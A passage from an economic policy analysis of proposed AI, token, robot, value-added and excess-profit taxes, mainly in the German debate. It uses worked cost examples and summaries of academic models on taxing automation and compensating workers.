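Neither version covers a company that installs an open-weight model, which anyone may copy and run, on its own machines, because there is no sale to tax and no outside company to count the tokens. Faivre and Cen think a low tax would drive few ordinary companies to build their own AI, because development is so expensive. But a downloaded model is already developed, so a company needs only the hardware and people to run it. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, and Faivre and Cen propose a tax on the electricity and water that data centers use. A tax on German data centers would cover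 models that firms run there, but not American data centers serving German customers. It would also affect ordinary web hosting unless officials could separate the electricity used for AI from the rest.

For Gates's second aim, the main weakness of taxing tokens is that token counts measure how much AI a company uses, not its effect on jobs. A nurse who dictates notes to a model and a call center that has dismissed its staff both use tokens. The helpful use may well consume more of them. A programmer working with an AI agent can use far more tokens in a day than a chatbot that answers simple questions about deliveries. Gates's exemption for beneficial uses has the same problem, since one hospital can use AI both to help staff and to replace them.

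Economists who support token taxes would exempt much more than that. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood recommend taxing consumer chatbots but not AI that companies use in manufacturing or research. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that a tax on business use would add up at each stage of production and discourage investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) Irwin and colleagues follow them and would leave business chatbots untaxed. This exemption would leave out the uses that worry Gates, since an employer that replaces a department with AI would owe nothing. A German tax designed this way would resemble a higher rate of value-added tax on private AI subscriptions. It could fund some retraining, and students, hobby users and people trying to keep up at work would pay for it.

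### Robots

An industrial robot is easier to see than a token but still hard to define. A welding arm would count under any definition. Self-checkout tills, combine harvesters and dishwashers also do work that people could do, but hardly anyone wants to tax dishwashers. If the law required some degree of autonomy, manufacturers would have a reason to sell the machine and its control software separately. A charge per robot would favor one large machine over two small ones. The comment on AI taxation by CDBF, a Swiss center for banking and financial law, treats physical form as irrelevant for tax purposes, since the same AI can sit in a computer, a network or an industrial robot. Its author argued in 2017 that "intelligent robots" could themselves become taxpayers. Robots are not legal persons and own nothing they could pay with, so most current plans tax the companies that use them.

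The robot's owner could file once a year, as for a vehicle tax, or the seller could collect the tax at the time of purchase. A government can also leave the robot untaxed and reduce the tax relief on buying it, which would address Gates's complaint that American employers can usually write off a robot right away. If a company that pays 30 percent tax on its profit buys a robot for €100,000, an immediate write-off lowers its tax bill by €30,000 in the first year. If it has to spread the deduction over five years, it saves €6,000 a year, which adds up to the same €30,000. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the delay costs the company about €2,700, or 2.7 percent of the robot's price.

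| Measure | Cost to the company, in today's money |
|---|---|
| Deduction spread over five years | about €2,700 |
| 10 percent purchase charge, itself deductible | €7,000 |
| 10 percent purchase charge, not deductible | €10,000 |
| No deduction for the robot at all | €30,000 |

A slower write-off is the gentlest of these measures and needs no new tax return, but it mostly brings revenue forward, which is a drawback for a government that has to fund retraining. The state collects more tax in the year of purchase and less in later years, and the total stays the same unless companies keep buying more robots. A company without profits also pays nothing extra at first, whereas it would owe a purchase charge regardless of its results. Both measures need a definition of a robot. Slowing the write-off for all machinery would avoid this, but it would also raise a bakery's initial tax bill when it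 buys an oven.

None of these measures covers software. An insurer that replaces its claims department with a software subscription buys no machine, and the jobs that Gates and Wildberger expect to change first are mostly office jobs like these. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in the working paper behind their article, advise against taxing robots as equipment for now but see no such objection to taxing services that robots provide to private customers, such as home cleaning. That tax would not apply to an employer that replaces staff with software either.

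### Value added

German critics of Wildberger's idea mostly start from the fact that wages fund social insurance. The day after his interview, Kipper (2026), in *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, collected experts' warnings that an AI tax would miss the cause of the social insurance system's problems, threaten mid-sized firms and stifle Germany's competitiveness. One answer, older than modern AI, is a value-added levy. It replaces the employer's contributions on wages with a charge on everything the firm adds to the value of what it buys, that is, on wages and profits together.

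Suppose employers pay contributions of 20 percent on wages. Firm A pays €8 million in wages and makes €2 million in profit, while firm B pays €2 million in wages and makes €8 million in profit.

| | Contributions at 20% of wages | Levy at 10% of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €1.6 million | €1 million |
| Firm B | €0.4 million | €1 million |
| Total | €2 million | €2 million |

The state collects the same amount, but firm B, which earns its profit with few people, pays two and a half times as much as before. Nobody has to define AI, a robot or a token, and firms already keep the figures needed in their accounts. If the levy covers gross value added, a firm with a lot of equipment also pays on the yearly wear on its machines. This helps explain the older name *Maschinensteuer* (machine tax), familiar from Austria, where social affairs minister Alfred Dallinger promoted such a levy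 in the 1980s.

*Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025), a note by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), follows the idea of a levy on value added through four decades. The economist Bert Rürup argued for it in 1987 as protection for the pension system. The German labor ministry took it up again in 2015 and 2016 and commissioned a report from four economists, Bach, Arnold, Mattes and Schratzenstaller. They expected the levy to raise employment in the short run but feared it would harm investment, productivity and growth in the long run. Rürup and Huchzermeier, by contrast, thought the change could benefit the economy as a whole and saw it as an option if digital technology destroyed many jobs. The Swiss government examined the question after a parliamentary request in 2017 and saw no need to act. Asked in 2025, the German ministry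 knew of no important new findings since its own report. The disagreement is therefore about investment, and it began before the AI systems that might now change the answer.

The idea has since gained new supporters. In August, the German financial services company MLP (2026) published a comment that called for cautiously broadening the base without raising total revenue, partly because AI applications are hard to define and value. Cornelißen goes further with what he calls an automation levy. Its rate would rise with the ratio of profit to staff costs, and firms could deduct what they spend on retraining people or moving them into other jobs. Small firms would be exempt, and the levy would be phased in gradually.

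Cornelißen ties the exemption to revenue or value added, not to the number of employees. Otherwise a law firm that used AI to shrink from 60 people to 20 would become exempt. He also measures each firm's current state rather than how much its staff has shrunk. A charge on staff cuts would fade after a few years, once the smaller workforce became the baseline, and a start-up that never hired many people would never pay it. To prevent avoidance, he would average profits over several years, assess corporate groups as a whole and cap the staff costs counted per employee, presumably to keep owners from disguising profit as large salaries.

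He admits that his levy makes some firms pay for job losses that others cause, but accepts this because the tax is meant to provide funding. His treatment of small firms is less convincing. When a law firm replaces clerks with software, he writes, part of the value moves to software companies, model developers and data centers, which then pay the levy. But they pay it only on value they add in Germany. If a company dismisses staff who earned €1 million and buys an American AI service for €400,000, its wages fall by €1 million and its profit rises by €600,000, so its value added falls by €400,000. At the rates used above, revenue from the levy falls by €40,000, whereas revenue from today's contributions would fall by €200,000. That is a large improvement, but the levy still misses the €400,000 paid to the American provider, which is the revenue Wildberger wanted to tax.

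A levy designed to raise the same total as before protects pension and health care funding but produces no new money for retraining. Funding retraining as well would require a higher rate than the one that replaces existing contributions.

The SPD's members of parliament moved in this direction before Wildberger spoke. Their paper of 4 September, presented in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Für zukunftsfeste Arbeit und ein krisenfestes Land* (2026), is mainly about work, including a say for employees, data protection and training. In the passage on money that Cornelißen quotes, the group warns that wage tax revenue may fall as machines take over more tasks. It therefore wants all working people, as well as "further sources of income and value creation" (in translation), to gradually contribute more to the welfare state. The passage doesn't specify an instrument or a rate. According to Frischholz,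 the paper's only concrete point on taxation concerns the local business tax on data centers. Municipalities share that tax according to the wages paid in each one, so a town with a large data center and few employees gets little of it. Changing the formula would move money between towns without raising more.

On the day the group met, eco (2026), the internet industry association, rejected what it described as plans for higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies.

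### Excess profits or automation

Julia Jirmann and Hauser disagree in *Surplus* about which problem a new tax should address. Both start by noting that the coalition had been arguing about an AI tax for weeks and that the finance minister, Klingbeil, wanted the proposals examined. Jirmann, a tax specialist at the campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, thinks an AI tax addresses the wrong problem. She wants effective international rules against profit shifting, an excess-profits tax and a tax on billionaires.

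An excess-profits tax applies only to profit above a level that the law defines as normal. If a company has €1 billion of capital and the law treats 8 percent as a normal return, its first €80 million of profit is exempt from the extra tax. If it made €200 million, it would owe the tax on €120 million, which at a rate of 25 percent comes to €30 million. The tax office would not need to know whether the profit came from AI, advertising or oil. If lawmakers wanted to tax only AI profits, they would again have to separate them from other profits. Companies would then have to report their AI profits separately or move their AI business into a subsidiary, two options that Faivre and Cen discuss.

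This base is a better match than revenue for Wildberger's wish to make the winners pay, because a company with a thin margin owes nothing. Anthropic would also have owed nothing for its third quarter, despite its $17 billion in sales. Profits that a group books in a low-tax country would escape too, so the tax needs Jirmann's rules against profit shifting. Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing profits above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, but warn that a high return can also be the reward for a risk that might have failed. A retraining program that depended on this tax would have plenty of money in some years and very little in others. The tax also wouldn't slow the replacement of workers, since an employer with ordinary profits could automate as before.

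Max Hauser, an editor at the magazine, defends an AI tax if it is understood as a tax on automation. That brings him closer to Gates and raises the hard question of how to identify automation in a company's accounts. Irwin and colleagues list an older proposal to tax employers when automation causes layoffs. An employer could avoid this tax by not replacing workers who retire, which would deny jobs to the young applicants Prien worries about. Cornelißen's ratio of profit to staff costs avoids that problem, but it makes a patent holder or a successful investment firm look heavily automated when it has just never needed many employees.

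| Tax base | Who files | What mainly escapes | Paying for retraining | Slowing replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sales | AI seller | In-house models, bundled features, free services | Suitable, even when sellers make losses | Weak, and only if AI prices rise |
| Tokens, including business use | AI seller, with checks by cloud companies | Models on a firm's own machines | Suitable, but a fixed charge needs frequent revision | Moderate; also hits uses that help workers |
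| Tokens, private customers only | AI seller | All use by employers | Possible, from a small base | None |
| Robots | Owner, or seller at purchase | Software, and machines outside the definition | Limited | Direct, for the machines it covers |
| Value added | Every firm above the exemption | Profits and AI services from abroad | Only if the rate exceeds the one that replaces existing contributions | Indirect, through cheaper labor |
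| Excess profits | Firms with unusually high profits | Loss-makers and shifted profits | Suitable, but irregular | None |

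## How each tax changes an employer's choice between a worker and a machine

An employer who only wants to keep costs down gives a task to a machine when the machine does it for less than a worker would, taxes included. The comparison has to cover the same amount of work, because a robot that costs half as much per hour but takes twice as long saves nothing. In symbols, the machine gets the task when

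$$\frac{m\,(1+t)}{q_m} < \frac{w\,(1+s)}{q_w}$$

Here *m* is the machine's hourly cost, *t* is the tax on it, *w* is the wage, *s* is the employer's charges on wages, and *q* is how much work each does in an hour. A robot or token tax raises *t*. An AI revenue tax falls on the seller, so it affects the employer only by raising *m*. Lower social contributions reduce *s*. All of these changes favor the worker, but they alter the employer's choice only if the two costs were already close.

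### Wages and the immediate write-off

Gates blames payroll tax and the immediate write-off of machines for pushing American employers toward replacing people. He is right about the payroll tax, but the write-off is a weaker argument because employers deduct wages immediately too.

Suppose a company pays 30 percent tax on its profit and spends €100,000 on staff, including contributions. Its tax bill falls by €30,000, so the staff cost it €70,000 after tax. A €100,000 robot with an immediate write-off also costs €70,000. Spreading the deduction over five years would add about €2,700 to the robot's after-tax cost, and its price would have to be nearly 4 percent lower to match the staff. The immediate write-off removes this disadvantage but doesn't make the robot cheaper than the staff. Companies already deduct AI subscriptions and token bills in the same year as running costs, so AI services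 don't need a write-off.

The write-off does change the tax on the return from an investment. Suppose a €100,000 machine brings in €110,000 after a year and is then worthless. If the company can deduct the price only when the money comes in, it pays 30 percent tax on the €10,000 gain and keeps €7,000, a return of 7 percent. With an immediate write-off, it saves €30,000 in tax at the time of purchase, so it puts up only €70,000 of its own money. A year later it pays 30 percent tax on the whole €110,000 and keeps €77,000, a return of 10 percent. This is the same return it would have earned without any profit tax, because the state has in effect paid 30 percent of the price and collected 30 percent of the proceeds.

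Companies that borrow to buy a machine can save even more tax, because they also deduct the interest. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, show that a full write-off then turns the tax on the machine's return into a subsidy if the lender's tax rate on the interest is lower than the company's tax rate on its profit. If shareholders provide the money instead, the write-off leaves only their own tax on dividends and share gains.

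### How heavily the United States taxes workers and machines

Acemoglu and colleagues, three economists then at MIT and Boston University, measured the total tax burden on labor and on machines. Their tax rate on labor is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that the worker doesn't get. They included payroll tax of 15.3 percent, income tax of about 10 percent, and a deduction for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at about 65 cents on the dollar. Their tax rate on machines is the share of the return that investors don't get, after accounting for corporate tax, the investors' own taxes and the write-off rules.

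| | 2000 | 2010s | After the 2017 tax reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | about 25.5% | about 25.5% | about 25.5% |
| Equipment and software | about 20% | about 10% | about 5% |

Also counting the public benefits that people lose when they find work raises the rate on labor to 33.5 percent. More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall in the rate on machines.

The gap between the two rates is wide, but they apply to different things. The tax on labor applies to everything the employer pays for the worker, while the tax on a machine applies only to the return, which is a small part of what the machine costs to use. By the study's figures, a $100,000 machine loses about $15,000 in value each year, and investors want a return of roughly $4,000 after tax. At a tax rate of 20 percent, the machine has to earn $5,000 on top of the lost value, or $20,000 in all. At 5 percent, it has to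 earn about $19,200. The fall in the tax rate since 2000 therefore made the machine only about 4 percent cheaper to use. The employer's half of the payroll tax, at 7.65 percent, adds more than 4 percent to the cost of a worker. The figures support Gates's conclusion, mainly because of the payroll tax.

Acemoglu and colleagues then put the tax rates into a model in which companies give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. They compared the tax cuts on machines between 2000 and the mid-2010s with three other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount.

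| Reform, starting from the tax rates of 2000 | Employment | Cost to the government per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts: tax on machines from 20% to 10% | +1.01% | $162,851 |
| Tax on labor from 25.5% to about 21% | +3.56% | $45,954 |
| Tax on machines down to 8.6%, plus an automation tax of 11.4% | +2.43% | $67,316 |
| Tax on labor down to 18.2%, tax on machines up to 26.7% | +5.06% | $32,378 |

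Cutting the tax on labor created more than three times as many jobs for the same money, partly because companies then automated less. In the last reform, the best in the model, the government taxes machines more heavily than workers and needs no special tax on automation.

The automation tax is for governments that can't go that far. With other taxes at their 2010s rates, the best automation tax is about 10 percent and raises employment by 1.14 percent. Companies then automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than 10 percent. Total output falls by only 0.1 percent, because the machines that the tax keeps out were hardly cheaper than the workers. Gates accepts the criticism that his tax is inefficient but replies that a richer society can tolerate a little inefficiency to keep people employed, and by these estimates the inefficiency would be very small.

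Unlike Gates's robot tax, the model's tax applies only to tasks that people still do almost as cheaply as machines. It would not apply to a robot that does a job for half the cost of a worker. Acemoglu and colleagues would in some cases subsidize such machines, since cheaper automated production can raise demand for the work that people still do.

Two economists criticized the proposal in comments printed with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. Lawrence Katz of Harvard doubted that a tax office could tell which investments were only slightly better than employing a worker, and expected companies to relabel equipment to avoid the tax. Eric Zwick of the University of Chicago said consultants already help American firms reclassify parts of buildings as equipment to get faster write-offs. He added that a faster write-off changes only when a company deducts the cost, so it is worth little when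 interest rates are low.

Zwick also objected to the model's assumption that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as weakly as the supply of labor does. The model uses an elasticity of 0.65, meaning that a 1 percent rise in what investors keep brings 0.65 percent more capital. Zwick cited estimates between 6 and 14, which would mean that a tax on machines drives away much more investment. In the discussion, Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10 percent, about the actual rate on equipment in the 2010s. The case for taxing machines at 27 percent is therefore much less certain than the finding that America taxes them lightly.

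Cheaper machines may not reduce employment. Zwick cited research that found unchanged or higher employment in areas whose companies gained most from faster write-offs. Another study he cited found that companies hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. A company that buys a second production line needs people to run it, even if each line employs fewer than before. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, a reply from the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, Watson opposes heavier taxes on investment on the grounds that they harm workers.

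### The write-off rules since 2025

The study covers American law only up to the 2017 reform, which allowed a full write-off through 2022 and then reduced it each year. By the start of 2025, companies could immediately write off only 40 percent of a new machine's price. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the full write-off for equipment bought after 19 January 2025, so Gates described the law correctly in August 2026. Since the federal tax rate on corporate profits is still 21 percent, the effective tax on machines is probably close to the study's 5 percent again.

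Germany charges wages much more heavily. Cornelißen puts social contributions in 2026 at about 42 percent of gross pay, up to an income ceiling, with employer and employee each paying roughly half. Income from machines and software carries no such charge, so a company that automates a job saves the employer's half as well as the wage.

German write-offs are less generous than American ones. Under a law passed in July 2025, companies can deduct up to 30 percent of a machine's remaining value each year if they buy it before the end of 2027. For a €100,000 robot with a ten-year life, that means €30,000 in the first year, €21,000 in the second and €14,700 in the third. With a 30 percent profit tax and 5 percent interest, the robot costs a company about €2,900 more than it would with an immediate write-off, compared with about €5,700 more if the deduction were spread evenly over ten years. The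 law therefore roughly halved the robot's disadvantage against wages. Since 2021, the German tax authorities have allowed companies to write off software and ordinary office computers within one year.

Germany sped up the write-off to attract investment. The economist Veronika Grimm said in a statement to parliament on the bill that the tax burden on German companies was relatively high by international standards. Bach (2025) noted in a statement for the research institute DIW that the economy had hardly grown since 2019. A German robot tax would work against this law by making some of the same machines more expensive again.

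### The $20 worker and the $10 robot

In Gates's own example, a worker paid $20 an hour loses the job to a robot that costs $10. The employer's payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to about $21.53. If the robot does the same work in the same time, the tax on it would have to exceed 115 percent before the employer kept the worker:

$$\frac{21.53}{10} - 1 \approx 1.15$$

Abolishing the payroll tax wouldn't save the job either, since the worker would still cost twice as much as the robot. The payroll tax accounts for only $1.53 of the $11.53 difference.

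Even Gates's 2017 idea of taxing the robot about as heavily as the worker would leave the robot cheaper. At the rates Acemoglu and colleagues used, the income tax and both halves of the payroll tax come to about $5 an hour on a $20 wage. Adding that to the robot's cost would raise it from $10 to $15 an hour, still $6.53 less than the worker's $21.53.

If the robot needed two hours for what the worker does in one, the same work would cost $20 by robot and $21.53 by hand, and an 8 percent tax would be enough to make the worker cheaper. The difference is often this small when a technology is new and someone still has to correct its mistakes.

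Timing also matters because most of a robot's cost comes at the start. Suppose $7 of the $10 is the purchase price, spread over the robot's working life, and $3 is for power and repairs. Once the employer has bought the robot and can't resell it, only the $3 counts in the decision to keep using it. A new yearly tax on robots already in use would have to exceed $18 an hour to bring the worker back. Cancelling an AI subscription is much easier than recovering the price of a robot, so a tax on AI services could in principle reverse some decisions to automate as well as prevent them.

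### A closer case in Germany

Suppose a German company can hire an office worker for €3,000 a month or buy an AI service that does the same work for €3,500 (both figures are invented). Without social contributions, the company would hire the worker. Employer contributions of about 21 percent raise the cost of the worker to €3,630, so the company buys the AI service and saves €130 a month.

If Germany then introduced a 3 percent tax on AI revenue and the seller passed all of it on, the service would cost €3,605. The company would still buy it, and the tax would bring in €105 a month. At 5 percent, the service would cost €3,675, and the company would hire the worker instead. Wildberger didn't ask for a tax that slows replacement, but an AI revenue tax can have that effect even if it is meant only to raise money for retraining.

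If the provider passes the full tax on to the customer, a 5 percent tax changes the decision only when the AI service costs between about €3,457 and €3,630 before tax. Below that range the company buys the service despite the tax, and above it the company would have hired the worker anyway. A token tax of 5 percent of the price would have the same effect on the employer, whatever the tax is called and whatever the money is for.

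Falling prices also shorten the delay. If the price of the service drops by 20 percent a year, a 5 percent tax postpones the switch by less than three months, and if the price halves every year, by less than one month. A government would have to keep raising the rate to protect the same job for years.

For people already in work, dismissal costs usually matter more than either tax. German severance pay often comes to half a month's pay for each year of service, or €15,000 for someone who has earned €3,000 a month for ten years. If replacing that worker saved €130 a month, the company would need more than nine years to recover the severance. A small difference in cost therefore matters most when an employee leaves or the company considers creating a new post. Young applicants would gain the most from a tax that tipped these decisions toward hiring.

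### Lower charges on wages

The government could also lower the cost of employing the worker. In the German example, the company would hire the person if employer contributions fell from 21 percent of the wage to less than about 16.7 percent, a cut of about €130 a month. Unlike an AI revenue tax, this cut would also help workers who compete with robots or with an AI model running on the company's own computers.

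The drawback of lower contributions is the lost revenue. A company with 100 workers at this wage would pay about €13,000 a month less, even if the choice between a worker and a machine was close for only one of the jobs. The state would have to replace that money, whereas an AI tax raises revenue from every company that keeps buying AI. Lower labor costs would also lead companies to hire for other tasks, which helps explain why tax cuts on labor did so well in the American simulation. Katz suggested subsidizing the wages of workers most at risk from automation, which would cost less but require officials to decide who those workers are.

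Germany could use the revenue from an AI tax to cut social security contributions. This would make the AI service more expensive and the worker cheaper, so a smaller tax would be enough to change the employer's choice. But that money would then be unavailable for the retraining that Wildberger wanted to fund.

Replacing employer contributions with a value-added levy would have a larger effect than a 5 percent AI tax. At a rate of 10 percent, buying the €3,500 service instead of hiring lowers the company's levy by €350, so the service effectively costs €3,150, while the worker costs €3,000. Companies would buy the service only if its price were below about €3,333, compared with €3,630 under today's contributions. Owners would bear part of the cost. The economists quoted by the Bundestag's research service describe the levy as a shift from capital income to labor income.

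### Would German businesses pay the tax?

German business groups considered what the same price increase would mean for companies that buy AI. On 16 October, Birgit Janik, head of tax at the e-commerce association bevh, called Wildberger's idea completely the wrong approach because a tax on using AI would in essence tax progress and productivity (press statement in Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern*, 2026). eco had already warned in September, in response to the SPD, of extra costs and red tape for companies that use AI. One of the experts in Kipper's report for ntv objected that the tax would threaten mid-sized firms and would not save the welfare state.

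Wildberger wanted to tax the companies that sell AI, while Janik spoke of a tax on using it. Her objection applies to his proposal only if sellers raise their prices in response. The next table shows what a 5 percent tax would do in the German example, depending on how much of it sellers pass on to customers.

| Share of the tax passed on | Price of the AI service | Cheaper choice for the company |
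|---|---|---|
| None | €3,500 | AI service |
| Half | €3,587.50 | AI service |
| Three quarters | €3,631.25 | Worker, by €1.25 |
| All | €3,675 | Worker |

If sellers absorb the tax, German businesses pay nothing extra, and the tax doesn't slow the replacement of workers. If sellers pass it on, German businesses pay it, as Janik says, and it begins to slow replacement, as Gates wants. If sellers pass on half, the company pays €87.50 more each month but still doesn't hire anyone, so it bears the extra cost that critics object to without the effect Gates wants.

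Pass-through depends on which side can more easily walk away. In a competitive market,

$$\text{pass-through} = \frac{e_s}{e_s + e_d}$$

where *e_s* measures how strongly sellers cut supply when they receive less, and *e_d* how strongly buyers cut purchases when they pay more. If sellers react four times as strongly as buyers, they pass on 80 percent of the tax. If buyers react four times as strongly, they pass on 20 percent. AI companies can use the same computers to serve customers in other countries, so they have little reason to accept less money from German ones. That points to high pass-through, and Google and Amazon did raise charges for business customers after some earlier digital taxes. Smaller sellers that the law exempts and free models that companies can run themselves would limit the increase, because buyers could switch to them.

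Sellers also have reason not to pass on the full tax when the machine and the worker cost nearly the same. A seller who knows that the worker costs €3,630 could charge €3,625 after a 5 percent tax, absorb the remaining €50 and keep the customer. This is possible only if the seller negotiates prices individually, as software companies do with large customers. Smaller firms usually pay the list price, so the critics' concern about them has some basis.

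At today's modest level of AI spending, the burden would still be small for most mid-sized companies, including a typical manufacturer. A company with €50 million in revenue that spends 1 percent of it on AI would pay €15,000 more a year under a fully passed-on 3 percent tax, or 0.03 percent of its revenue. The threat that the experts described is real for firms that rely more heavily on AI. A translation agency with €2 million in revenue might spend €400,000 on AI and make €100,000 in profit. The same tax would cost it €12,000, or 12 percent of its profit, and an Austrian agency bidding for the same contract wouldn't pay it unless the customer's location counted.

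The tax can also hurt the workers it is supposed to protect if their employer faces foreign competition. Katz cited research on French industry which found that automation increased employment in industries that compete internationally but not in others. A German exporter that needs AI to match its rivals' prices may lose orders, and then cut jobs, if the tax makes AI more expensive. A local tax adviser faces less risk because nearby competitors pay the same tax.

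## What economic models say about taxing automation or compensating workers

Economists who object to a robot tax usually start from a result that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that a government should not tax the inputs companies use in production, even if its other taxes do some damage. It should let companies produce as cheaply as they can and then tax what people earn or spend. Robots and the AI services that businesses buy are both inputs, so the result counts against a robot tax, a token tax and an AI revenue tax.

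### The case for leaving machines untaxed

Suppose a company can make a batch of parts for €100 by hand or €90 with a robot. A 15 percent tax raises the robot's cost to €103.50, so the company keeps making them by hand. The government collects nothing, and the economy spends €10 more on each batch than necessary. Without the tax, that €10 would become a higher profit, a lower price or a higher wage. The government could tax this gain and give part of it to the worker who lost the job.

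Value-added tax follows this rule because businesses can deduct the tax on their purchases. An AI revenue tax without such a deduction breaks it, however well the government spends the money. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use of AI for the same reason. To fund retraining, as Wildberger intended, the 1971 result favors income tax or value-added tax, which is close to the position he took after his retreat.

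The result depends on strong assumptions. The government must be able to tax every kind of work at its own rate. To compensate call-center agents for AI, it would have to tax an agent less than a nurse when both earn €35,000, but existing income taxes depend only on the amount earned. Markets must also be competitive, without large untaxed profits, which is doubtful for AI. If a few foreign sellers earn high profits and can't pass a tax on to their customers, Germany could take some of those profits without changing how its own companies produce.

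Most later models keep competitive markets and drop the assumption about taxing each kind of work separately.

### Taxing robots to narrow the wage gap

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, divide workers into routine and non-routine. A robot in their model is any input that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, so it can be software. In the simplest version, a routine worker earns what a robot costs for the same work, including tax, so a 5 percent robot tax raises routine wages by 5 percent. With the numbers they chose to fit the American economy, the tax also lowers non-routine wages by about 5 percent.

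The narrower wage gap matters because the government can't see which workers do routine work. Suppose it supports people who earn €3,000 a month. A routine worker on €20 an hour needs 150 hours to earn that, while a non-routine worker on €30 needs only 100. If the support is generous, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to claim it. With the tax, the routine worker earns €21 an hour and needs about 143 hours, while the non-routine worker earns about €28.50 and needs about 105. Cutting hours to claim the support now saves non-routine workers less time, so the government can pay routine workers more before others start claiming it too.

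A small robot tax does this while wasting very little output. If everybody keeps working the same hours, a 1 percent tax in this simple version wastes about 0.01 percent of the output that depends on non-routine workers, a 5 percent tax about 0.26 percent, and a 10 percent tax about 0.9 percent. Because the waste grows much faster than the rate, the best tax is above zero but low.

The full model follows generations over decades. People choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The government wants to help older routine workers, who chose before robots became cheap, but it also wants young people to choose non-routine work. It therefore taxes robots until the older workers retire. The next table shows the best tax in the paper's 2020 revision, as a share of the robot's price.

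| Scenario | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in 2018, robot prices fall at their past pace | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Start in 2018, robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Start in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0% |

These rates include what American companies already pay. Rebelo and colleagues put the existing tax on machines at 1.8 percent of the purchase price after the 2017 reform, so the first decade would add only about 3.3 percentage points. With faster progress, the tax is slightly higher at first but almost useless ten years later. By then, discouraging companies from using very cheap robots wastes more output, and routine workers work so few hours that supporting their wages helps them little.

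Compared with the best income tax alone, the robot tax is worth an average of 0.21 percent of consumption, or €84 a year for a household that spends €40,000. Some older routine workers gain as much as 2.2 percent, while non-routine workers of the same generations lose about as much.

The plan also depends on a promise that later governments will want to break. To steer young people into non-routine work, the government announces that routine workers will get little help in future. Thirty years later, some people will have chosen routine work anyway and be unable to switch, and a new government would have the same reason to tax robots to help them. Taxes meant to be temporary also often last. Germany introduced its solidarity surcharge in 1991 for one year, and high earners and companies still pay it.

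### When machines replace people in the middle

A robot tax narrows the wage gap only if the people it protects earn less than everyone else. In the model in Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), routine workers often earn less than engineers and managers but more than people in manual jobs that are hard to automate, such as cleaning. Raising routine wages therefore narrows the gap with engineers but widens the gap with cleaners. This makes it unclear whether the government should tax robots or subsidize them, according to a 2017 seminar abstract for the paper.

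In the published version, the best policy is to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. The draft *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) had favored a small tax whose benefit faded as robot prices fell, which is nearly the opposite. The change matters less than it seems because most of the gain comes from adjusting the income tax. Thuemmel finds that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing.

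### Calculating the tax from wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid describing how machines and workers combine. They let people differ in any number of skills, and they need to know only how much robots change wages at each level of the pay scale. When robots widen the gaps, the government has to redistribute more through the income tax, which discourages work and costs revenue. The robot tax charges the buyer for that loss. In a simplified form, their formula is

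$$t \approx \sum_{z} \tau_z \cdot \frac{x_z}{M} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \cdot \eta_z$$

Here *τ* is the income tax rate on an extra dollar earned in wage group *z*, *x* is the group's total earnings, and *M* is the country's spending on robots. *ε* measures how strongly people change their hours when their pay changes, and *η* is the percentage by which 1 percent more robots widens the wage gap between neighboring groups.

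For the United States, they used estimates of how industrial robots affected local wages between 1990 and 2007. On average, 10 percent more robots widened wage gaps by only about 0.05 percent. But total American wages were 245 times the spending on robots, so even a slight change in wages is large compared with the price of a robot. In the 2022 draft, this gave a tax of about 4.3 percent, or 6.4 percent under a different assumption about working hours. The published range is lower, 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an article for MIT's news office. Werning told Dizikes that people who imagine a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

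In an example with a single type of machine, Costinot and Werning show that the best tax falls as machines improve, even though inequality rises. The tax depends on how much the last machine bought changes wages, and each additional machine changes them less than the one before.

They also calculate the best tax on machines when the government can't change its income tax. If the income tax rate is fixed at 27 percent and the government cares only about the poorest, the best machine tax rises to about 126 percent. If the same government can also set the income tax, the best machine tax is about 5 percent. Reforming the income tax raises welfare far more than any tax on machines does, so a very high robot tax is mainly a poor substitute for that reform.

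These figures are for factory robots and would be different for AI, possibly with the opposite sign. The formula gives a tax of zero if AI lowers all wages by the same percentage. Gates and Wildberger both expect AI to reach programmers early, and programmers earn well above the average. If AI lowers their pay more than it lowers cleaners' pay, it narrows wage gaps, and the formula would produce a subsidy. Customer service staff earn less, so for them it would produce a tax. A finance ministry would need estimates of AI's effect on wages across the pay scale before it could use the formula to set a token tax.

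### Slowing automation for workers who can't borrow

The models described so far justify a robot tax as a way to redistribute income. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason that holds even if the government does not want to redistribute. Workers whose occupation is automated lose pay, then recover some of it after moving to other work. They would like to borrow in the meantime, but banks rarely lend to people who have just lost a job.

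Suppose automation costs a worker €1,000 this year and brings them €1,150 in five years. At 2 percent interest, that later €1,150 is worth about €1,040 today, so the change looks like a gain. But a worker with no savings who is behind on the rent may need €1,300 in five years to make up for losing €1,000 today, which would make the change a loss for them. Companies plan with the market interest rate, so they automate too early from that worker's point of view.

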